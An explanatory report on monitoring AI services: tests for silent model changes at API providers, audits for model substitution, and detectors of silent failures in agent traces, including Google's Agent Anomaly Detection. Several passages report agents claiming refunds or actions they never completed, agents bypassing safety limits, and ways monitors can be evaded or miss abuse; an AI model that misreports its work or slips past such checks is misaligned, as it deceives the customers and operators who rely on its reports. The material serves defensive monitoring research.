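The field study covered 189 endpoints at 10 providers for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. Every hour, Chauvin and colleagues compared an endpoint's latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They raised an alarm only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They did not use a p-value for this decision.

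This rule is demanding, since an S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the two-token example, with an S of 0.23, would not have raised an alarm. The study therefore probably missed many small changes of the kind the method detected in the benchmark.

The tests found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Fireworks had nine in a combined 4.1 years of tracking across 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 years across 19. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues point out that users might expect those models to be especially stable, since anyone can download a fixed copy. However, OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had only 37 of the 189 endpoints, so most of the sample was probably open-weight models anyway.

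Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The study therefore has no confirmed cases, and it does not establish how many of the 37 changes made answers worse. At least one was probably superficial. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a change in how the software converts tokens to text.

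A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), found better evidence of model changes without using log probabilities, which only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) returned on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. The method uses prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. At the lowest possible temperature, the setting that controls randomness, a model normally gives its top token every time. On a near-tie it gives sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can make it always give the same one. The researchers found such prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

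They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. A customer who missed the notice could easily have kept using the old model's name without knowing about the switch.

### The cost of testing every hour

Testing 189 endpoints every hour means 4,536 tests a day. If each test raised an alarm when its p-value was below 0.1%, there would be about 4.5 false alarms a day even if no endpoint ever changed. Chauvin and colleagues tracked their endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours, so this threshold could have produced around 375 false alarms, ten times the number of changes they reported. False alarms would also tend to come in runs, because tests an hour apart share most of their data.

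The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) use it in *You've Changed* because they compare many features of a model's text, including its vocabulary and emotional tone. Testing 189 endpoints hourly means 4,536 tests a day, so keeping the daily chance of any false alarm at 5% would require a threshold of 0.05/4,536, or about 0.000011. A permutation test with ten responses on each side can only just produce a p-value that small. Most subtle changes would then go undetected unless the tester bought more responses.

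Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid setting a new threshold for every look at the data by treating the test as a series of bets:

1. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money.
2. Before each batch of answers, the tester bets that the old and new models' scores will differ in a particular way.
3. The outcome multiplies the money. If the models behave the same, the tester cannot expect to make a profit, however cleverly he bets.
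4. The tester raises an alarm if the total reaches 20.

If an endpoint has not changed, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the tester checks every hour for years. If a real change makes each batch multiply the total by 1.5, the total passes 20 after eight batches. For 189 unchanged endpoints, there would be an average of at most about nine false alarms before any restarts, compared with 4.5 a day. The tester has to start again after each alarm, which allows further false alarms.

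*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and uses a related method to accumulate evidence of change. In trials, it detected a new model, a new version and a change of software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, whose team confirmed it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

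Some services vary so much that "change" is hard to define. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's Kimi K2 endpoint raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, raised none. An operator who received alarms every few hours would soon ignore them, even if each reflected a real difference.

### Different or worse?

In 2023, researchers disagreed publicly about what a change in a model's answers means. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered these dated versions separately, so the study measured known updates rather than detecting hidden ones. Its most famous result was that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers, and many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating.

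*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the first version of the study had asked only about primes. The essay's own test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers showed that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". On this evidence, neither version could do the task, and OpenAI's update had mainly changed the default guess. The study had also marked code as a failure if GPT-4 added other text around it, without checking whether the code was correct. The essay concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost capability.

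In a revised version, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. This result and the essay's may both be right, because the tests used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which more than half of all composites are even, and the March model could recognise those easily. The essay's composites had no factor below 30. In June, GPT-4 also no longer followed requests to write out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four, a change that ordinary telemetry could have revealed.

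James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. Whether a model has improved overall may matter little to a business that has built software around its answers. A program that expects only code will fail if the model adds a friendly introduction, even if the code is good.

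A tester who cares about one kind of behaviour can score the answers for it, which Richter and colleagues call behavioural shift auditing. In one experiment they removed the safety training from three models in stages and scored the answers for toxicity. Using up to 2,000 answers, their test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. The tester can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores, for example, changes no larger than those caused by a different randomness setting. This makes an alarm more meaningful, but the tester must choose the behaviour in advance. The method is also poorly suited to finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off.

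Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that switching on a model's reasoning can hide a change in its behaviour. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests looked unaffected until 90% of the advice was harmful, whereas its behaviour got steadily worse as the share increased when reasoning was off. Kaplan therefore recommends testing models with reasoning both on and off. He studied only two small models, only one of which could reason, so larger models may behave differently.

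### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

A test that compares a service with its own past cannot detect a fault that was there from the start. For open-weight models, a tester can instead compare the service with a copy of the published model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from both and measure how similar they are, position by position:

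distance = similarity within the copy's answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two

If the average similarities are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.25, the distance is 0.14. If all three are equal, it is zero. A test of this kind found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models deviated from the published versions in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints were as far from the original as a different model would be. But distance was only moderately related to accuracy on a programming test, so a large deviation does not always mean worse answers.

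Dishonest providers might also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. To make their tests harder to recognise, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use prompts that resemble ordinary traffic and send each one only once. They generate many answers to the same prompt with their own copy of the genuine model, score all the answers, and see where the service's answer ranks. If the service is genuine, its answers should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

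Honest providers differ too, because they may choose another temperature, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, usually without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that when the thresholds of the two previous tests were set to tolerate such differences, neither could detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model. Its method measures how unlikely each answer is under the advertised model. An honest provider's choice of settings tends to shift this measure for all the answers together, so the method adjusts for the overall shift and counts the answers that remain very unlikely.

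This test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. But it detected nothing in one comparison, where the substitute was an older model from the same family. Any such test is weaker when only a few bad answers are mixed in with good ones, as happened with the averages for Claude's misrouted requests.

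Whether a change of settings should raise an alarm depends on the tester's purpose. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit companies that resell access to models. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The audit can fail a reseller that serves the right model with different settings. That result would wrongly accuse the reseller of fraud, but a customer whose software depends on the model's exact behaviour would still want to know about the change.

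### What a fixed prompt leaves out

If the kitchenware shop's assistant has given the wrong returns deadline since its launch, sending it "x" every hour will never reveal the mistake. If someone then corrects the instructions, the log probabilities may well change and raise an alarm, which the shop would have to investigate.

Short prompts also miss faults that affect only long or unusual inputs. A model might mishandle documents of more than 100,000 tokens, or questions in Welsh, and still answer "x" as before. The tests can also miss changes that appear later in an answer. For example, Chauvin and colleagues describe a provider making its model stop writing sooner during busy periods, which might leave the first token unchanged. They think such cases are rare, because most changes to a model affect all its probabilities at least slightly. This is probably true of retraining, but less so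 of faults in the surrounding software, such as the one that deleted reasoning in Claude Code, which began only after an hour's pause.

Providers can also make the test harder to run. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider that wanted to hide changes could store its old response to "x" and keep returning it. The tester could then vary the prompts, but this would cost more.

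Fixed-prompt tests cannot detect misuse by other people, because testers see only the answers to their own requests. A thief could send thousands of requests from a stolen account to an unchanged model, and every hourly test would pass. To notice the theft, the operator would need records of who is using the service and how.

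## Silent failures in the traces of AI agents

An agent's trace records the steps it takes to finish a task, which a one-token test does not cover. The trace resembles a Hadoop log, which records the steps for each block, so researchers have applied similar methods to it. They mostly want to find silent failures, which cause no error, crash or unusual delay.

Pathak and colleagues reported in 2025 that their detectors classified up to 98% of runs correctly. Later studies reported much worse results, probably in large part because they counted different things as failures.

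### Two assistants and 16 features

Pathak and colleagues used OpenTelemetry to collect traces from two assistants. One answers questions about the stock market, using three agents and nine tools. The other researches and writes documents, using nine agents and six tools. They varied the user's question, the model and the quality of the system prompt, because each can change the path an agent takes.

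The paper lists the stock-market dataset as 4,275 runs, but its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The total of 4,725 is almost certainly right, since the study used 525 questions, three kinds of system prompt and three models, and 525 × 3 × 3 = 4,725. The second dataset has 894 runs, of which 573 are anomalous.

The researchers reduced each trace to 16 features, such as token counts, delays, the number of steps and the number of different tools, and compared several detectors. The most accurate was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and learns from runs labelled as normal or anomalous. Support vector data description (SVDD) was the best of the detectors that learned only from normal runs.

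SVDD treats each run as a point with one coordinate per feature. It draws the smallest ball that holds most of the normal points, choosing a centre and a radius R that minimise

R² + C × Σ ξᵢ

Here ξᵢ measures how far normal run i lies outside the ball (zero if it lies inside), and C sets the penalty for leaving runs outside it. SVDD flags a new run if it falls outside the ball. Most versions transform the data first so that the boundary can bend around the normal runs.

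Suppose the kitchenware shop uses two features, the number of tool calls and the number of tokens in thousands. Its normal runs centre on 2 tool calls and 3,000 tokens, and the radius is 1.5. A run with 5 tool calls and 7,000 tokens lies √(3² + 4²) = 5 from the centre, so SVDD flags it. The kettle conversation, with one tool call and about 3,000 tokens including the assistant's instructions, lies only about 1 from the centre, so SVDD doesn't flag it.

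SVDD classified 96% of the stock-market test runs correctly. Pathak and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, but their other figures are enough to calculate them. The test set had 438 anomalous runs and about 271 normal ones. SVDD found 422 of the anomalous runs with a precision of 97.9%, so it must have flagged 431 runs, nine of them normal. That is a false-alarm rate of 9/271, or about 3.3%.

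Precision was high mainly because 62% of the test runs were anomalous. If only 1% of runs failed, the same error rates would give a precision of

0.963 × 0.01 / (0.963 × 0.01 + 0.033 × 0.99) = 23%

The same calculation for other detectors gives the following figures, with the stock-market assistant first and the writing assistant second:

| Detector | Learns from | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision if 1% of runs fail |
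|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | labelled normal and anomalous runs | 97%; 99% | 0.4%; 12% | 73%; 8% |
| SVDD | normal runs | 96%; 98% | 3.3%; 24% | 23%; 4% |
| K-means clustering | unlabelled runs | 95%; 81% | 31%; 14% | 3%; 5% |

The 73% precision is very uncertain because XGBoost raised only one false alarm on the stock-market test. An actual false-alarm rate of 2% would be consistent with that result and would cut the precision to about a third.

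### Labels that overlap with the features

Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous if it contained an error, a departure from the path an expert expected, or a cycle. They counted any repeated use of an agent or tool as a cycle, so if a customer asks the shop about two orders and the assistant looks up both, the run is an anomaly.

The features that most influenced XGBoost and SVDD included the number of tool calls, the total number of steps and the number of unique steps. When the total exceeds the number of unique steps, the agent has repeated a step, which is close to the definition of a cycle. The detectors could therefore recover part of the labelling rule from these two counts without learning whether the agent had completed its task.

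Cycles appeared in 51% of the anomalous stock-market runs and errors in 43%. The labelling script read the errors from the status fields in the trace, as an ordinary alarm could have done, so they weren't silent.

Runs that took a wrong path without a cycle or an error are harder to detect. There were at least 192 of these (2,921 − 1,484 − 1,245), which would put about 29 in the test set. If the test set had only 29, and all 16 of SVDD's misses were among them, its recall on these runs was 45%. The recall would be higher if some runs had both a cycle and an error, because there would then be more than 192 runs with neither. Pathak and colleagues' error analysis also suggests that such runs are harder to detect. The missed runs tended to be short, with values in the normal range, and SVDD missed all 13 of the anomalies that XGBoost missed.

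The labels didn't depend on whether the final answer was right. The researchers list missing details in the answer as an example of silent failure, but their labelling rule doesn't check for them. They would probably have labelled the kettle conversation normal, because the assistant looked up the order once and replied.

### Agents that give up politely

Naagarajan and Streif (2026) judged runs by their outcome in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Their dataset, SILENT-Bench, uses τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A run succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the right state. Their main detection test used 660 runs by a small Llama model, of which only 64 succeeded. Stronger agents would fail less often and perhaps in different ways.

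Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped when it could still have finished the task. In a typical example from a larger Llama model, the agent looked up a customer's details and then transferred her to a human without changing her reservation. No tool returned an error, and the hand-off was polite.

The researchers compared simple measurements with a detector that uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Just before each step, they recorded 4,096 of these numbers. For each one, they calculated how many standard deviations it lay from its average in successful runs, then combined the results:

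distance = √(average of the squared deviations)

With only three numbers and deviations of 1, 2 and 2, the distance would be √(9/3), or about 1.7. A run's score is the largest distance among its steps. Like SVDD, the method needs only good runs to learn from.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail | Where an operator could find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 | trace |
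| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 | token counts, roughly |
| Unusual sequences of tools | 0.619 | not reported | not reported | tool names in the trace |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 | content log |
| A language model's judgement | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 | content log |
| Distance in activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 | inside the model |

Ordinary telemetry contains only the first three signals. Step count was the best of them, and on airline tasks it did almost as well as activations. Overall, the 95% intervals for step count (0.652–0.777) and activations (0.708–0.857) overlap. The main statistical tests compared activations with transcript length and text similarity, so their advantage over step count is less certain. Part of the activation score also reflected length, and adjusting for length lowered the score to 0.679.

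Failing agents in the airline domain worked longer than successful ones before giving up, while those in the retail domain had slightly shorter runs than successful ones. An alarm for long conversations would therefore help detect failures in the airline domain but do slightly worse than guessing in retail.

An operator can record activations only if it runs the model itself or its provider supplies them. A company that uses a model through an API usually gets at most the log probabilities of tokens, and these may be a poor substitute. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that removing measures based on token probabilities did not change its detector's AUROC. The detector did need tool outputs, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

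The performance of text similarity depended heavily on who was writing to the agent. It scored 0.805 in an earlier set of runs, where GPT-4o played the customers, but only 0.547 when a Qwen model played them. Activations improved slightly with the same change, from 0.781 to 0.810. This suggests that a shift in inputs could ruin a text-based detector in a real service even if the agent's behaviour had not changed.

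The language-model judge, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, classified 99% of the runs as failures. Ranking the runs by the probabilities behind its verdicts was slightly worse than guessing. One reason is that the right outcome depends on the database. Sometimes the agent should change nothing, so a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as one that missed a required change.

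The activation detector also performed poorly when no tool returned an error. Across 73 failures and 62 successes of this kind, its AUROC was 0.624, with an interval of 0.523 to 0.720.

Activations gave mixed results in detecting wrong answers, scoring between 0.63 and 0.81 for four models on school arithmetic problems, where a silent failure was a confident wrong answer. These problems are closer to the kettle case, but an arithmetic slip and a wrong returns policy may look quite different inside a model. If the shop's instructions contain an outdated deadline, a model that repeats it is working normally.

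Naagarajan and Streif also combined activations, tool errors and text similarity into one detector, and set its threshold to flag 10% of successful runs. It found 63% of failures. Its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. They recommend using such a detector to choose which runs people review first.

### Finding the step that went wrong

An engineer who knows that a run failed still has to find out where. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the internal representations from 100 successful runs to predict how these develop from step to step. In a failed run, the steps furthest from the prediction are the likely points of failure. The method outperformed language models that read the run, and it was at least 200 times faster. But someone must already know that the run failed, and the method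 needs internal data that ordinary telemetry lacks.

Labels can also distort results. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found that only 66 (11%) contained a decisive step, meaning one that made the goal unreachable. For the others, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On one set of retail runs, a rule that always picked the last step was right 96% of the time. When they counted only failures with a verified decisive step, the same kind of rule was right 44% of the time, about as often as random guessing (43%).

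### When the agent says it succeeded

Some agents fail and then claim success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 1,730 failed runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 36% of them, the agent said it had completed an action, such as a refund, when the database showed it had not. The share was just under half for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that customers who can check the result may prevent false claims, although the domains also differ in other ways.

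Advani tested whether five language models could recognise false successes, using several prompts. None achieved an AUROC above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The models tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. The best models available in late 2026 are newer and may do better, but a judge that can't inspect the database still has to infer what happened from the transcript.

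A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored about 0.67. An operator would therefore need some labelled failures from its own service.

Advani also reports that if staff reviewed the 10% of runs with the highest scores, they would find 72% of false successes using the classifier's scores and 13% using the best judge's. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes.

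The study's highest score, 0.95, comes from AppWorld, a test of agents that use email, shopping and other personal apps. The classifier used only the sequence of requests that the agent sent to the apps, which is close to what a trace without content would contain. But every run in this part of the study had failed, so the result doesn't show that request sequences can separate successful runs from failed ones. The classifier separated agents that reported success from those that admitted failure, which an operator could learn by reading the agent's report.

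The sequences do suggest a useful check, though, because the false successes often contained many requests to read data and none to change it. If the shop's assistant writes "your refund is on its way" and the trace has no successful call to `issue_refund`, the claim is almost certainly false. A program could compare the reply with the tool names, without needing examples of normal runs. It would miss a refund for the wrong order, because that trace would contain the expected call.

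### Reading the whole run

Another approach is to train a model to read everything the agent did. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made training data by inserting errors into good runs and having a language model continue each run from there. Some of the altered runs failed, some took unnecessary steps, and in others the agent carried on when it should have stopped. The dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them altered.

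Training on these runs raised a small Qwen model's F-measure from 70% to 82%. The gain was much larger when the model had to identify the exact step and quote roughly what was wrong with it, which it did in 54% of cases, up from 6%. A model twice the size without this training did no better than the original.

The trained model also reached an F-measure of 83% on a type of task that Liu and colleagues had left out of its training. But the same procedure had produced the errors for every type of task, so the model may partly have learned to detect where one author stopped and another took over, a clue that real failures would not contain. Its precision would also be lower in a service where most runs succeed.

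Even real loops are only weak evidence of failure. Shu and colleagues defined a search loop as at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. Among coding agents, such loops appeared in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. An alarm for search loops would have had a precision of 34%, hardly better than the 27% from picking runs at random. Task difficulty may explain part of that small gap, since loops were about twice as common on hard tasks as on easy ones. Failed runs also tended to be longer than successful ones, but the two ranges of length overlapped considerably.

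### Which failures change the shape of a run

Errors, delays and repeated calls change the statuses, times or counts in a trace. Omissions and plausible wrong turns can leave all of these within their normal range. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested faults of both kinds by causing them deliberately. They ran five systems of agents with ten types of fault, 25 times each, and gave the traces to five language models. Each model could name up to three suspected faults per trace:

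| Fault | Sign in the trace | Cases in which a model named it, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | error status | 23 to 25 |
| A request to another agent times out | error status | 6 to 23 |
| Another agent answers 15 seconds late | longer duration, often hidden by normal variation | 7 to 13 |
| A tool answers 15 seconds late | longer duration | 0 to 11 |
| An agent repeats a call | same tool and input at least three times | 2 to 12 |
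| A tool returns far too much text | larger output | 0 to 8 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | unexpected agent name | 0 to 10 |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | unexpected tool name | 0 to 5 |
| Something alters a tool's output | wrong content | 0 to 5 |
| A safety check approves a forbidden request | an ordinary approval | 0 or 1 |

The models did badly on some faults that a simple program could find. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model, detected only two of the 25 loops, although the traces it received listed how often each call was repeated. A rule that counted repeated calls would have found all 25, because the researchers had checked that each loop contained at least three identical calls. The rule would also have raised some false alarms, for example on a trace with 1,591 identical requests from software checking a queue, where the fault was something else.

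It therefore seems sensible to use counts and timers to detect changes in a trace's shape, and to reserve language models for checking its content, where they are more likely to help.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model recognised oversized tool outputs 55 percentage points more often, and slow tools 35 points more often, when it was given a normal run of the same task for comparison. The comparison didn't help with the safety check, because the record of a wrong approval looks the same as that of a right one. A real service would also rarely have a matching normal run.

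An agent's mistake can be even harder to trace when every later step works properly. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built artificial runs in which an agent chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and later steps found and updated that record without an error. Given only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, five language models detected almost every failure but located its origin in at most 0.5% of cases.

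Detection was easy because each run ended with a check that compared the record with the expected result and logged the mismatch. Most services lack such a check. The models needed the content of the agent's decisions to locate the origin of a failure. Their accuracy ranged from 34% to 97% with the complete trace and fell to zero when Zhu and Pu removed that content. Some models also named a single cause when the visible evidence fitted two causes equally well. Two of the five models did so every time, even after instructions to consider whether the evidence was sufficient.

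Operators can write a check for a known failure, but it mostly helps prevent repeats. Wu reviewed 15 of the silent incidents in his personal-assistant system and found that its existing rules had prevented none of them. Rules added afterwards could stop 87% from recurring. The checks can also fail silently, as 67 of them did by running empty commands for months.

Omissions are also hard to find, because they leave no text or event to search for. *Insights Generator* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing large collections of traces, suggests searching for what a run would contain if the agent had taken the missing step, then comparing the runs that have it with those that don't. The shop could search for conversations in which the assistant opened the faulty-goods policy, then look at the other conversations about broken products. This would show whether the assistant sometimes skips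 the policy. If it had never opened the policy, the search would return nothing, and someone would have to know that the assistant should have opened it.

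## Google's anomaly detector for business agents, 2026

In April 2026, Google announced Agent Anomaly Detection, a monitoring service for the platform it sells to companies for building and running AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes the service as a combination of statistical models and a language model that acts as a judge. Research on agent traces suggests a similar division of work, using counts that take little compute to find runs with an unusual shape and language models to check their content. The service works alongside an existing product, Agent Threat Detection, which looks for known signs of attack, such as connections to internet addresses with a bad record.

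### What it reads and looks for

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* explains that the service reads an agent's OpenTelemetry logs and traces after the agent has produced them, so it doesn't slow the agent down. It has three layers:

1. Statistical models and small machine-learning models scan all traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A language model reads those sessions, decides whether each one is a threat and explains its verdict in ordinary words.
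3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls, including the history of their parameters.

Google lists five categories of threat. The last column of this table is an inference from its descriptions:

| Category | What it covers | Where signs are likely to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | unsafe combinations of tools, altered parameters, hidden instructions in documents | tool names and parameters |
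| Identity and privilege abuse | false personas; tricking an agent into using its own permissions for someone else | mostly in the text, since each call may be permitted |
| Cascading failures | endless loops, repeated retries, faults that spread between agents | counts and error codes |
| Rogue agents | abandoning a role, bypassing safety limits, departing from instructions | mostly in the text |
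| Resource exhaustion | excessive use of computing power, tokens or network capacity | token counts and durations |

The first four come from a list of risks by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The categories include ordinary faults as well as attacks, but not wrong answers. The kitchenware shop's reply about the kettle would fit a category only if the assistant's instructions stated the right policy and the assistant had not followed it.

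Each finding goes to Google's security dashboard with a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions. According to Google Cloud's documentation, findings also include references to the relevant trace records and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how likely the session is to contain a true anomaly. Staff could use the score to decide which findings to read first, but a true anomaly isn't necessarily misuse.

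The detector needs prompts and outputs, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default, so customers must log this content and let Google's scanners read it. The logs must also be in Google's US storage, which could be an obstacle for companies that must keep users' conversations elsewhere. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Google introduced a separate log in October 2026 that records token counts, delays and error codes but never prompts or responses. That log alone would not be enough for the detector.

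Agents must also run on Google's runtime and use a recent version of its Python development kit. The service doesn't discover or list agents that fail to meet the requirements. It analyses the others only after the customer turns on analysis for each one. As of early December 2026, the service was still in private preview, and companies had to request access.

### An agent that lists the whole catalogue

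*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool called `list_inventory`. A user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls the tool repeatedly, each time with a different offset (the starting position in the catalogue), until it has retrieved everything. This pattern can be unusual even if there is no error or explicit policy violation.

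Suppose the catalogue has 12,000 items, so a full copy takes 120 calls. A detector like DeepLog, which checks each event against the few before it, would probably accept every call, because users often ask for another page of results. Counting the calls in each session would work better. If a normal session averages three calls, with a standard deviation of two, 120 calls is more than 58 standard deviations above the average.

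The history of the offsets rules out a simple loop, which the count alone cannot do. An agent stuck in a loop might request the same page 120 times, but this one requests items 1 to 100, then 101 to 200, and so on without a gap, so the user now has the whole catalogue. The user could be a thief or an employee checking the stock, since both would need every page.

To tell them apart, the language model in the second layer would need facts that are mostly outside the session:

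| Question | Where the answer is likely to be |
|---|---|
| Who is the user, and what is their job? | the company's staff records, if the log contains a user ID |
| Is a stock-take due? | the warehouse calendar |
| May this user see the whole catalogue? | the company's access rules |
| Is the catalogue secret? | the company's policies; a public price list needs less protection than supplier costs |
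| Has the user done this before? | logs of earlier sessions |
| Where did the list go? | later tool calls if the agent sent it, but possibly nowhere if the user copied it from the screen |

Google says that the second layer distinguishes complex business logic from unauthorised action. It can do this reliably only if it has the company's rules and the user's permissions, because a reason the user gives in the conversation, such as "I'm doing the stock-take", may be false. Without that information, the most useful verdict may be that the session is unusual and a manager should ask the user about it.

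A thief could avoid detection by the call count by taking five pages a day for 24 days. Each session would have five calls, only one standard deviation above the average. Since May 2026, Google's prompt and output logs have included a user ID, which Google Cloud says allows better tracking of anomalous tool interactions. An operator could use the ID to add up each user's calls over a month, though this would not catch a thief who used 24 accounts once each.

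One of the service's detectors runs about two minutes behind the conversation. If the whole service had the same delay, each call took two seconds and the session looked unusual after 20 calls, the finding would appear after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. The agent would have listed 80 of the 120 pages before anyone could read it.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Layering saves money, but the first layer limits what the whole system can catch. Suppose a platform handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are bad. The first layer passes on 1% of all sessions, so the language model reads 10,000. If these include 60 of the bad sessions and the model recognises 95% of them, the system catches 57. A perfect model would catch 60, because the other 40 never reach it. In general,

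overall recall = first layer's recall × reviewer's recall

so no improvement in the reviewer can lift this system above 60%.

The first layer still makes the reviewer's job much easier. Bad sessions make up 0.01% of all traffic but 0.6% of what the model reads, which is 60 times as much. The operator can also loosen the first layer. The following figures assume that each review costs two cents, and that the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the normal sessions it reads:

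| Sessions passed to the reviewer | Bad sessions among them | Daily cost of reviews | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | $200 | 57 | 99 | 36% |
| 5% | 85 | $1,000 | 81 | 499 | 14% |
| all | 100 | $20,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Forwarding five times as many sessions catches 24 more bad ones but adds 400 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed bad session would do. The top row is probably too optimistic, since sessions that look unusual also tend to be harder to judge.

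An average of 60% can also hide large differences between kinds of abuse. If half of the 100 bad sessions waste tokens and half are quiet thefts, the first layer might pass 49 of the token-wasting sessions and 11 of the thefts to the language model. The system could then catch at most 22% of the thefts, however well the language model detected theft.

Operators will find it hard to measure what the first layer misses. In this example, 40 bad sessions are spread among the 990,000 that nobody reviews, or about one in 25,000. If staff read a random sample of 10,000, there would be about a two-in-three chance that it contained no bad sessions. They would have to read about 250,000 to expect to find ten. Staging bad sessions and counting how many the system flags takes less work, although staged abuse may be easier to detect than real abuse.

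### Google's test of one detector

The only published accuracy figures appear to come from a staged test of this kind. *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Token Misuse detector, which looks for sessions that produce large amounts of needless text. Google gives three typical patterns: a user asks for an enormous reply, an assistant keeps rewriting its last answer without returning to the source material, or a user keeps asking for more variations without working towards a result.

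A token count alone cannot identify these, because a lawyer reviewing a stack of contracts also uses many tokens. The detector therefore checks every session for warning signs, such as a sharp rise in token use from one reply to the next. If a session looks unusual, Google's Gemini model reads the full exchange.

For the test, Google simulated sessions in which people used an assistant to review legal documents. Some sessions were everyday work, some were heavy but legitimate, and in others the user wasted tokens on purpose. Google caught 29% of the misuse sessions without the new detector and 76% with it, and the heavy legitimate sessions set off no extra false alarms.

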